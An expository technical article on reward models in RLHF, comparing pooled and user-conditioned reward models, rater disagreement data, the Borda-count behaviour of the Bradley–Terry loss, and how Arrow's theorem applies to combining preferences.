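# Conditioning reward models on the individual user instead of pooling raters' preferences

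## From pairwise choices to a reward model, with and without the user

A reward model scores answers to prompts. Chatbot developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train or steer the chatbot's language model. The reward model usually receives only the prompt and the answer, with no information about the user, so an answer gets the same score whoever reads it. People disagree about which answers are better, so that single score has to strike some balance between their preferences.

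Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, covers this problem of combining many people's rankings into one. Its best-known result, Arrow's theorem, shows that no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions all at once. Some machine-learning researchers have responded by giving the reward model information about the individual user, so that it predicts what that person would choose rather than what people choose on the whole.

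### How choices become scores

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with raters, who read a prompt and two answers and pick the better one. Their choices serve as training data. Some datasets record more detail. In MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 pairs, four raters judged each pair and could also call a tie or mark their preference as slight (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Diverging Preferences*, 2024). When several raters have judged the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's choice as the label, but they can also keep every rater's choice as a separate training example.

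A choice shows which answer the rater liked better but not by how much. To get from choices to scores, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of choosing one answer over another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, r is the score, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt doesn't change them, and a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

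Training uses the same formula to infer scores from choices. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the rater's choice. When the scores give an answer a 73% chance of being chosen, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose that answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the other one. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the total loss over all comparisons. If 73 of 100 raters picked y₁ and 27 picked y₂, the best fit scores y₁ about 1 higher than y₂.

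The same gap fits two different populations. In one, each person would pick y₁ 73% of the time. In the other, 73% of people would always pick y₁ and 27% would always pick y₂. If each person judges the pair once and the data do not record who judged what, the counts are not enough to tell which population produced them.

Developers then use the scores to train or steer the policy, the language model that produces the answers, toward answers the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also leave the policy unchanged, generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the top score. Either way, the raters' choices affect the answers only through the scores, so a disagreement among raters that the scores do not represent cannot affect the answers.

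### Pooled and conditioned reward models

A pooled reward model learns from all raters' comparisons without information about who made them. A conditioned reward model takes information about the user, the person whom the system answers, as a further input:

pooled: r(x, y)

conditioned: r(x, y, u)

The user context u is whatever information about the user the model receives. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that both scores also depend on u. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like answers with careful caveats. A pooled model fitted to those shares scores the direct answer about 0.4 higher, and a policy that maximizes this score then gives everybody direct answers. A conditioned model with an informative u can score the direct answer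 much higher for some users and much lower for others.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls what the pooled model lacks "hidden context", meaning anything that influenced a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is the most obvious example. In the paper's example, an assistant for college applicants has paying customers who mostly come from well-off families. Most say no when asked whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on that feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money. Siththaranjan et al. also prove that pooled training combines such conflicting feedback according to a voting rule called the Borda count. If u included income, the model could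 score the same paragraph about the grant differently for different applicants. Other influences on the comparison, such as the rater's mood or the day of the week, would stay hidden.

Researchers have tried several kinds of user context. The simplest is an identifier for each person, to which the model attaches a few learned numbers, but this doesn't work for new users who have made no choices. Another is the user's past choices. The method in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) turns a small number of a user's comparisons into a vector and conditions the reward model on it. A third is a written profile. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, found that one profile could be used for a range of comparisons and that 16 to 32 expressed preferences were enough to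 infer it well. Finally, u can be a demographic group, such as a country, an age band or a political leaning.

Training a separate reward model for each person is hard because each user supplies only a few comparisons. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a model fitted to so little data will overfit, that is, reproduce the accidents of those choices. Conditioned models therefore share most of their parameters across users and learn them from everyone's data. However, supplying u doesn't guarantee that the scores depend on it. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this by putting a user's past comparisons into the reward model's prompt and then reversing all the labels. The scores hardly changed, even though the prompt now described someone with exactly opposite tastes.

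### What "personalised" can refer to

Raters and users are different people in most systems. Gârbacea puts the ratio at a few thousand raters to billions of users. Raters also often judge answers on behalf of a stranger. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked answers to prompts from a hypothetical user. Such a ranking mixes what the rater likes with what the rater thinks the user wants. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) avoided this mixture by having 87 participants judge answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. When raters and users differ, a conditioned model has to generalize from the raters' contexts and choices to people who never rated anything.

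It also matters whether the policy or the reward model receives the user context. A chatbot with a memory feature typically adds stored facts about the user to the policy's prompt. This changes what the policy writes, but if it was trained with a pooled reward model, it learned how to use such facts from scores that were the same for everyone. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested the effect of adding facts to the prompt. One language model answered each question twice, once with nine retrieved facts about the participant in its prompt and once without. With ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer that drew on their memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the plain one in 41.9%, and otherwise rated the two about the same. When the model was told to personalise wherever possible, they preferred the personalised answer in 34.6% of comparisons and the plain one in 49.3%. The test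 used pairs selected because the memories made a large difference, so these are not rates for everyday use. They do show that a policy can have a lot of information about a person and still produce answers that person likes less. A conditioned reward model is meant to predict that reaction, and its scores can be used to choose among a policy's answers or to train the policy.

*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) describes "personalised" reward models, but it uses one model per group of workers rather than one per individual. How much this matters depends on how alike the members of a group are, and the evidence is fairly clear that people of the same nationality differ in the values they prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples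 from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each, some written to express traditional or secular values, others to stress either security or self-expression. In all five countries, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of these values. A reward model conditioned on country alone would therefore still pool the preferences of people with different values.

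### How often raters agree

This matters because raters often disagree. Published figures for how often two raters pick the same answer range from about 65%, which Pitis and colleagues cite as typical of poor agreement on two-way choices, to nearly 80% on 300 samples in *TaP* (2025). Chance would give 50%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted the pairs on which raters took opposite sides and at least one had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

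Part of the disagreement is noise. Ten participants in the memory study came back after three days and judged 75 of their own comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% where they had first called it much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but if each choice is an independent draw with a fixed probability for that person and pair, someone who repeats 68% of their choices picks their own more likely option at most 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so no reward model can predict them better than that, whatever it receives as u. Throwing out a few careless raters would probably not fix this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the variation in each rater's answers on a single theme with a random baseline and finds a continuous spread rather than a separate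 cluster of bad raters, with most people more consistent than chance.

Unclear prompts also lower agreement. One HelpSteer2 prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer introduced itself as a server and listed its strengths, while the other just printed a command prompt. Two raters with identical tastes could split on this pair because they read the request differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted samples of rater disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each, and found an underspecified task in 20% of the MultiPref cases and 22% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Differences over length were more common, at 38% and 44%. Other causes included format, literary taste, technical depth and outright errors in an answer, the last at 14% and 24%. The researchers inferred these causes by reading the pairs and agreed with one another only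 moderately (kappa just under 0.6), so the percentages are rough. Still, when one answer about whether to give a gold or a silver necklace is 53 words long and the other is 356, a preference for the shorter one is hard to call a mistake.

Differences in values go deeper than this. Participants in CoVal wrote what they wanted from an answer about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One asked for no moral or religious commentary, another for the relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues describe some of the views in their data as irreconcilable and say that there is no single correct way to aggregate them. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, make a similar case from Malaysia, where the year of independence can be 1957 or 1963 depending on whether one means the Federation of Malaya or the larger country formed later. They had 20 Malaysians mark answers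 as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt, and on 79% of 107 prompts at least two different answers won a majority. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted about 65% of all answers, and accepting them at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons better support the claim that the rejected answers had some merit.

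Of these sources of disagreement, information about the user can capture the part of a person's choices that is stable and differs from other people's. It may also help with an unclear prompt, though asking what the person meant could help more, and it cannot remove noise. Comparing how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with others on the same pairs measures the stable, individual part. Subtracting one of the 68% and 65% figures above from the other would be a mistake, because they come from different people judging different material.

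Suppose, though, that the stable part is large and a conditioned model predicts it well. The aggregation problem was how to get one defensible ordering from many conflicting ones, and perhaps nobody needs that ordering if each answer concerns only the person who asked for it. But users of a conditioned model share its parameters and sometimes the answer itself, and some answers affect people who never asked for them. Does conditioning on the user solve the aggregation problem, avoid it, or move it elsewhere?

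## How a pooled reward model combines disagreeing raters

When developers choose a loss function for a pooled reward model, they also choose a rule for settling disagreements among raters, usually without intending to. An and Du (2026) make the broader point in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the loss in preference learning acts as a voting rule even when designers mean to stay neutral. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the rule for the Bradley–Terry loss is the Borda count.

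### The Borda count theorem

Take n possible answers to one prompt. Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins, across all raters and whatever else influences their choices. An answer ties with itself, so p(a, a) = ½. The Borda count of a is its average result:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b)

In an election, the same rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. By the theorem, the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts if every pair is equally likely to be compared, the data are unlimited, and each answer's score can take any value. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly.

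The proof starts from the Bradley–Terry loss plus a small penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(a)². Without the penalty, raising the score of an answer that wins every comparison would always lower the loss, and no best fit would exist. With it, exactly one set of scores minimises the loss, and at that minimum the derivative with respect to each score is zero. Up to a constant absorbed into λ, this means that for every answer a:

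λ r(a) + Σ_{c≠a} [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0

Each bracket is the predicted win rate of a against c minus the actual one. Apart from the penalty, then, the best fit makes an answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. Moving the p terms to the right and adding ½ to both sides for the tie of a with itself gives:

λ r(a) + Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = n · BC(a)

The sum now runs over all the answers, so the left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer a. One answer therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

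Only the totals have to match, so the model can get individual comparisons badly wrong. In an example from the same paper, answer a is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Answer b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the other 10%, who all belong to the group that gets nothing from a. Answer c is worth 2 to everyone. So 60% of people prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. The Borda counts are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c, which puts b first, although a majority prefers a to each alternative and a has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for b and 2 for c). Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these shares without a penalty gives b a score about 1.17 above c, and a about 1.03 above c. The model then predicts that b beats a 54% of the time, when the actual share is 40%. No three scores could reproduce all the shares, because b and c would need equal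 scores for a to beat each of them 60% of the time, and b could not then beat c 90% of the time.

### What happens to strong preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues also express the Borda count in terms of how much people value each answer:

BC(a) = average over people z of F_z(u(a, z))

Here u(a, z) is the value of answer a to person z, and F_z is that person's distribution function, which gives the share of answers that z values less than a given answer, with ties counting half. The Borda count is therefore an average of percentiles. If a person's values follow a bell curve, F_z is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so improving an answer from average to good moves it up many places in that person's ranking, while improving it from very good to life-changing barely moves it.

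The Pell Grant paragraph in the college admissions example has this problem. Suppose that 80% of the assistant's users lose 1 from seeing it, because it wastes their time, and 20% gain 10. The average effect of showing it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, a clear gain. But only 20% of comparisons favor showing it over leaving it out. With just these two options, each person's preferred option is at 0.75 on that person's scale and the other is at 0.25, whether the difference is worth 1 or 10. The Borda counts are therefore 0.35 for showing the paragraph and 0.65 for omitting it, and the pooled model scores showing it about 1.4 lower. The counts and the model's scores would be the same if the students gained 1,000 instead of 10. Fitting the same data better would not help, because anonymous comparisons do not in general contain enough information to recover the average.

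A similar thing can happen without a neglected minority. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) imagine three equally large groups rating summaries. The first group values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, while medium ones average 1. But if raters choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, the medium summary ranks first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative. Despite this thin margin, a policy that maximizes the score will write medium summaries, which no group strongly wants.

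Giving less weight to strong preferences can be desirable. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Percentiles also stop someone who feels strongly about everything from outweighing everyone else. Some kinds of hidden context don't harm the ranking either. If they only add random noise to people's valuations, with the same distribution for every answer, the pooled scores rank the answers in the same order as their average values, under mild conditions on the noise. Careless or inconsistent raters are therefore a smaller problem for pooling than raters who consistently want something different.

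### Detecting disagreement without knowing who disagrees

To find out where hidden context matters, the same researchers developed distributional preference learning. Their reward model outputs a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a), and the predicted chance that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

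where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some people love and others hate will lose fairly often even to poor alternatives. A large s(a) lets the model fit this, because it pulls all the predicted win rates of a towards 50%. The explained variance, r², is the variance of the means across answers divided by that variance plus the average of s(a)². It would be 1 if the prompt and answer accounted for all the variation in value, and hidden context lowers it.

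The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Most prompts in the harmlessness part tried to provoke harmful behaviour, so a model could guess from the prompt which criterion applied. To prevent this, the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other criterion. The explained variance was 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but fell to 0.53 when they combined the two sets without indicating which criterion applied.

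The drop is in the right direction, but this was a fairly easy test because the researchers had mixed two criteria that often conflict, and GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it used the same criterion. r² also depends heavily on the version of the model. A version that spreads probability over ten fixed values gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three sets. Its r² for harmlessness alone was therefore 0.53, the same as the other version's r² for the mixed data, so r² is useful for comparing datasets under one version but means little by itself.

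The spread can also make a system more cautious. The researchers collected 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. When the researchers instead scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its ten-value distribution, this dropped to 13%, and accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

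Distributional preference learning cannot identify which user wants which answer. The Pell Grant paragraph might get a very wide distribution, but the distribution would be the same for every applicant. Scoring the paragraph by its worst case, the wealthy applicant's wasted minute, would make matters worse, because everyone would then get the answer without the grant. Anonymous data also limit how well the spread can be estimated. Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator in a broad standard class can reliably recover how much the difference in value between two answers varies across types of user, unless the data contain some information about the raters. The spread that a distributional model estimates therefore depends partly on its assumptions, such as the normal curve.

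### The choice of answer pairs changes the ranking

The Borda theorem assumes that all pairs come up equally often. In practice, raters usually compare whatever answers a language model happened to generate. Shirali and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by replacing the plain average in the Borda count with one that weights each rival answer by how often it appears in the data. They prove the result for direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and note that the analysis carries over to RLHF.

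Their example has two equally common types of user and three answers:

| Answer | Value to type A | Value to type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y₂ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| y₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

y₁ and y₂ are almost tied, with y₂ winning 50.2% of their comparisons, but y₁ beats y₃ 57% of the time and y₂ beats it only 52% of the time. If y₃ makes up 2% of the sampled answers and the other two appear equally often, y₂ scores highest, but if y₃ makes up 4%, y₁ does. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data of the same kind would not restore the old order. (This is how the Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.) If everyone shared the same values and chose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, how often each answer is sampled would not matter with unlimited data, because one set of scores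 would fit every pair.

To see how common such reversals might be, the researchers took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much groups of respondents valued each answer option, and computed the Borda rankings under different sampling weights. Reweighting could change the ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. In half of the cases where the ranking could change, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. On a question about considering an electric car, equal weights gave first place to an option that none of three political groups ranked first, and a shift of 20% displaced it. These results are calculated from estimated values and count any ranking that could change under some sampling, so the 20% figure for questions isn't a forecast for any real training set. But they suggest that a pooled ranking can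 depend on how the options are sampled as well as on what the raters prefer.

### Ranking a unanimously preferred answer lower

When scores can take any value, the Borda count ranks answer a above answer b if everybody prefers a to b. This is because a beats any other answer at least as often as b does, and it also beats b, so its count is higher. This guarantee, which social choice theorists call Pareto optimality, can fail when the model has to compute its scores from features of the answers.

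*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, which represent each answer as a list of numbers and score it with a weighted sum of them. Developers produce such a model when they keep a language model's internal representation of the text fixed and train only a final layer on top. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, or nearly any other convex loss, sometimes ranks an answer below one that every rater considers worse.

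Their counterexample has three answers, a, b and c, each with a near-copy. Two thirds of the raters value an answer at the sum of its two features, and the other third value it at minus its first feature. The numbers below differ slightly from the original because *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) found an incorrect but correctable value in the proof.

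| Answer | Features | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | about 0.9 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | about 0.5 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| copy of c | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | just below 0 |

Two thirds of the raters rank a, b and c in one order, and one third rank them in the reverse order. The scores that best fit this split are evenly spaced. The first feature is already evenly spaced, at 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c, so the fitted model gives the second feature almost no weight. The copy of c has a slightly lower first feature than c and a higher second one. The one third prefer the copy because its first feature is lower, and the two thirds prefer it because the gain on the second feature outweighs the loss on the first. Every rater therefore prefers the copy to c, but the fitted model scores it lower because its score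 depends almost entirely on the first feature.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this by the limited size of the model's weights. When raters disagree about a pair, some of them chose each answer, so a large score gap in either direction raises the loss. This keeps the weights small. The fit then sets these limited weights to suit pairs that are common or have very different features. The two versions of c are so alike that ranking them wrongly barely raises the loss.

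It would also do the users almost no harm, which is one reason not to be too alarmed by this particular example. Another is that unanimity is rare among many raters, as Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge. They consider the result more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and an answer can be better on all of them and still score lower. The failure can also occur with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer, though the polynomial counterexample needs more answers as the degree rises (8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10). Better data may help more. Under some further assumptions, a linear model gives the higher score to an answer that every rater prefers if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point evenly in every direction.

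It is less clear how often linear models violate unanimous preferences in practice. Nasipuri and colleagues compared an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model with one they fitted specifically to respect unanimous and majority preferences. On a dataset that recorded each rater's choices, their model had about 16% fewer violations of the two combined, so some of the ordinary model's violations were avoidable.

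### Why a rater might lie

Under the Borda count, a rater can sometimes get a better result by misreporting. Suppose that three raters prefer b to a to c, and two prefer a to b to c. Each rater gives an answer one point for every answer they rank below it, so b gets 8 points, a gets 7 and c gets 0. If the two raters in the minority still rank a first but claim to prefer c to b, b drops to 6 and a wins with 7. A pooled reward model trained on these comparisons would then score a highest.

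*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) formally defines a training procedure without this weakness. A procedure is strategyproof if, whatever data the other raters supply, no rater can expect a better policy by their own standards from labelling according to false preferences than from labelling honestly. A looser version allows raters to gain at most a small amount ε from false labelling.

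In theory raters have an incentive to lie, but how much it matters in practice depends on who does the rating. People paid to rate answers may never use the chatbot themselves and have little reason to lie. A company or political group whose members supply many of the ratings has more to gain. But it has to know which answers are close rivals, because lying about the wrong pair can help an answer its members like even less.

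## Arrow's theorem and how far it applies to reward models

Under the Borda count, adding a third answer can reverse the order of two others. Developers who dislike this might look for a better rule, but Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, limits what they can find. It covers every aggregation rule that turns a preference profile, the list of all individuals' rankings of the same options, into one collective ranking. With three or more options and a finite number of people, no such rule meets all five of these conditions:

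- It produces a result for every possible preference profile (unrestricted domain).
- The result is a complete and transitive ranking. It compares every pair of options, possibly as a tie, and if it places a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, it places a at least as high as c.
- If everyone prefers a to b, the result places a above b (unanimity, or Pareto optimality).
- The order of a and b in the result depends only on how each individual ranks a against b (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
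- Nobody is a dictator, a person whose preference for one option over another always prevails, whatever everyone else prefers.

With only two options, majority voting meets all five conditions. The last condition is especially weak. Mishra (2023) points out in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that a rule that let two people decide everything would still meet it, though few would call the result democratic.

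### Why power shrinks to one person

The usual proof is about decisive groups. A group is decisive if the collective ranking places one option above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else thinks. The unanimity condition makes the whole population decisive. The proof then uses the other conditions to show that a smaller group is also decisive, and then a still smaller one.

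The proof first shows that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose the collective ranking puts a above b whenever everyone in the group prefers a to b and everyone outside it prefers b to a. Now suppose there is a third option, c. The members rank a first, b second and c third. The outsiders rank b above both a and c, and may rank a and c either way. The collective ranking puts a above b by assumption, and b above c because everyone agrees on that order. By transitivity, it must put a above c. By independence, that order depends only on how people rank a against c, and the outsiders could have ranked those two either way. The collective ranking therefore puts a above c whenever all the members do. Similar arguments with c in other positions extend the group's power to every pair.

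Next, take a decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts, G₁ and G₂. Unrestricted domain allows the following profile:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G₁ | a, b, c |
| G₂ | b, c, a |
| Everyone else | c, a, b |

Both parts of the group prefer b to c, so the result places b above c. If it also places a above c, then G₁ is decisive by the previous step, because only G₁ prefers a to c. Otherwise, c is at least as high as a, so b, which is above c, is also above a. Only G₂ prefers b to a, so G₂ is decisive. The decisive part can be split again in the same way until it contains only one person, who is a dictator.

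### Checking a pooled reward model against the conditions

Suppose first that each answer's score can take any value, as in the Borda theorem. With the small penalty used in that theorem, training yields scores for any set of comparisons, so the domain is unrestricted. Sorting answers by score always gives a complete and transitive ranking. The Borda count respects unanimity, and it gives equal weight to raters who supply the same comparisons, so no rater is a dictator.

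Unanimity is less certain to hold in a real reward model, as the counterexample for linear models showed. Such a model also has to score answers that no rater has seen, so *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) restates unanimity for the whole population and all possible answers. If everyone would prefer one answer to another by more than some margin ε, the preferred answer must score higher by more than ε, even if neither appeared in training. The guarantee that Hollender and Kraiczy prove for linear models with idealized data also covers unseen pairs.

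Independence fails even in the ideal case. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows this with five people who rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third.

Red beats green for all five people and beats blue for two, for a total of 7 pairwise wins. Blue beats both red and green for the other three people, for a total of 6. Green beats blue for two people, for a total of 2. Red therefore wins the Borda count. Without green, blue beats red by 3 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. The Bradley–Terry scores change in the same way. When the model is fitted to all three colours, red scores about 0.3 above blue and is predicted to win 58% of comparisons between the two, but it actually wins 40%. When the model is fitted to red and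 blue alone, blue scores about 0.4 above red.

Green matters because the two people who prefer red rank it between red and blue, which puts red two positions above blue, while the three who prefer blue place it only one position above red. Red therefore gains four points over blue from the first group and loses three to the second. This might be a good reason to choose red if positions measured how strongly people felt, but they depend on which other options are available. If we add a pale blue that everyone ranks just below blue, blue gets 11 points and red gets 9, so blue is first again.

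### Does the theorem transfer?

Mishra applies the theorem to RLHF, with raters as the voters and a language model's outputs as the options. Under this mapping, any rule for combining raters' preferences that produces a transitive ranking and respects unanimity and independence must let one rater decide the ranking. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule exists for training a model democratically. This claim is looser than the theorem, which allows many rules that treat all raters equally and fail only independence. Mishra's list of conditions also omits unrestricted domain, without which the theorem is false.

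Dai and Fleisig are more cautious because reward modelling differs from an election in several ways. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In reward modelling, the possible prompts and answers are endless, each rater judges only a few pairs, and only a few raters see each answer. A reward model must also score new answers, whereas an election only has to produce a winner or a set of winners. Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that direct public input is unworkable, since which conditions are desirable depends on the decision being made.

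Some of these differences do not weaken the theorem. It needs only three options, so it still applies when there are vastly more. Having less data does not avoid it either, because complete rankings are a special case of pairwise comparisons, and a training procedure that cannot meet the conditions when every rater has compared everything does not become sound when most of the comparisons are missing.

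The need to generalize matters more because it changes what independence can reasonably require. To score a pair that nobody has compared, a reward model has to learn from other pairs. Independence would forbid this if it applied to the training data, and no one would want a model that obeyed it. Dai and Fleisig distinguish predicting people's preferences about new answers from combining the preferences of different people, and observe that RLHF research has dealt almost only with prediction. Independence restricts only the combining. It allows a model to predict a rater's view of a new pair from their habit of choosing the shorter answer, but it doesn't allow people's opinions of a third answer to affect how their combined preferences rank two others. A pooled model cannot separate the two tasks because it fits one set of scores to everyone's comparisons.

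Gârbacea, who argues for personalised models, cites Arrow's theorem as "conceptual motivation" and concedes that its formal conditions do not transfer directly to RLHF. The theorem is about rankings of separate options, while RLHF fits continuous scores to choice probabilities. Gârbacea still takes from the theorem the idea that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral between values.

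It makes little difference to the theorem that a reward model outputs scores, because sorting the scores gives a ranking. Ge and colleagues apply Arrow-style conditions to reward models in this way. Numerical inputs could matter more. If people choose more consistently when they care more, repeated choices contain information about strength of preference that a ranking lacks. But numbers help only if they are comparable between people. Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, proves a version of the theorem for algorithms that learn from three or more sources, which could be individuals or hospitals. Each source gives every candidate model a numerical error. Muandet requires that the algorithm's choice stay the same if one source's errors are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant, which means treating errors from different sources as not comparable.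 Together with versions of unanimity and independence, this requirement leaves only algorithms that minimize one source's error and ignore the rest.

The theorem is hardly needed for the standard pooled model, because the colour example already shows which condition fails. It does show that changing the loss function would not produce a model that meets all five conditions, provided raters' preferences are unrestricted. Gârbacea's weaker conclusion about neutrality seems right, even if some details of how the theorem applies to reward models remain unsettled.

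### Ways around the theorem

One way to avoid Arrow's result is to assume that some preference profiles never occur. Suppose answers differ only in length, and everybody has a favourite length and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. With an odd number of people, majority voting on each pair then always yields a transitive ranking and meets the remaining conditions. The proof above no longer works because nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle option last, whereas each of a, b and c comes last for somebody in the proof's profile. The colour example is single-peaked if the colours are lined up as green, red, blue, and majority voting ranks blue first, red second and green third.

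Avoiding Arrow's theorem in this way requires people's preferences to be single-peaked, which developers cannot ensure. Someone who wants either a one-line answer or a full derivation, but nothing in between, violates this assumption. Answers also differ in tone, caution and political slant, so they can rarely be ordered along a single dimension. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, recommends the same restriction for a different reason, which is that it also allows rules under which nobody gains by lying.

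Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use more information than rankings. If developers knew how much each person valued each answer on a common scale, they could add up the values and rank answers by their totals. This ranking would be transitive, respect unanimity, have no dictator, and order any two answers without regard to a third. In the Pell Grant example, this method would favor showing the paragraph. But developers can't learn these values from anonymous comparisons, and someone has to decide what makes one person's 10 equal to another's.

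Most voting rules give up independence. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow is that a rule whose only input is rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, small ruling groups and individuals with a veto. The economist Eric Maskin has proposed a weaker version, in which the order of two options may also depend on how many other options each person ranks between them. Stanford lists the Borda count as meeting this version along with unrestricted domain, unanimity and the absence of a dictator. In the colour example, the weaker version permits the reversal because two of the five people rank green between red and blue.

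*Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a rule's failure of independence changes the result, by removing each candidate in turn and counting how many pairs of the remaining candidates swap places. A score of 1 means no pair ever swaps, and 0 means every removal reverses the entire ranking. The colour example scores two thirds, because removing green swaps red and blue, while removing red or blue changes nothing. The paper compares five voting rules on 1,070 Scottish local elections and on simulated ballots. The Borda count consistently scored highest, and it also did best on a measure of how far the result respects majority preferences.

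This is less reassuring for chatbots than for elections. A ward election has a short list of distinct candidates (five in one Renfrewshire ward in 2022), whereas a language model can produce any number of nearly identical answers. Conitzer and colleagues note that the Borda count handles near-copies badly, as the pale blue example showed. Other rules also give up independence but offer stronger guarantees. Ge and colleagues designed one for linear reward models with two guarantees that standard training lacks. It always respects unanimity, and if some linear model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule produces that ranking.

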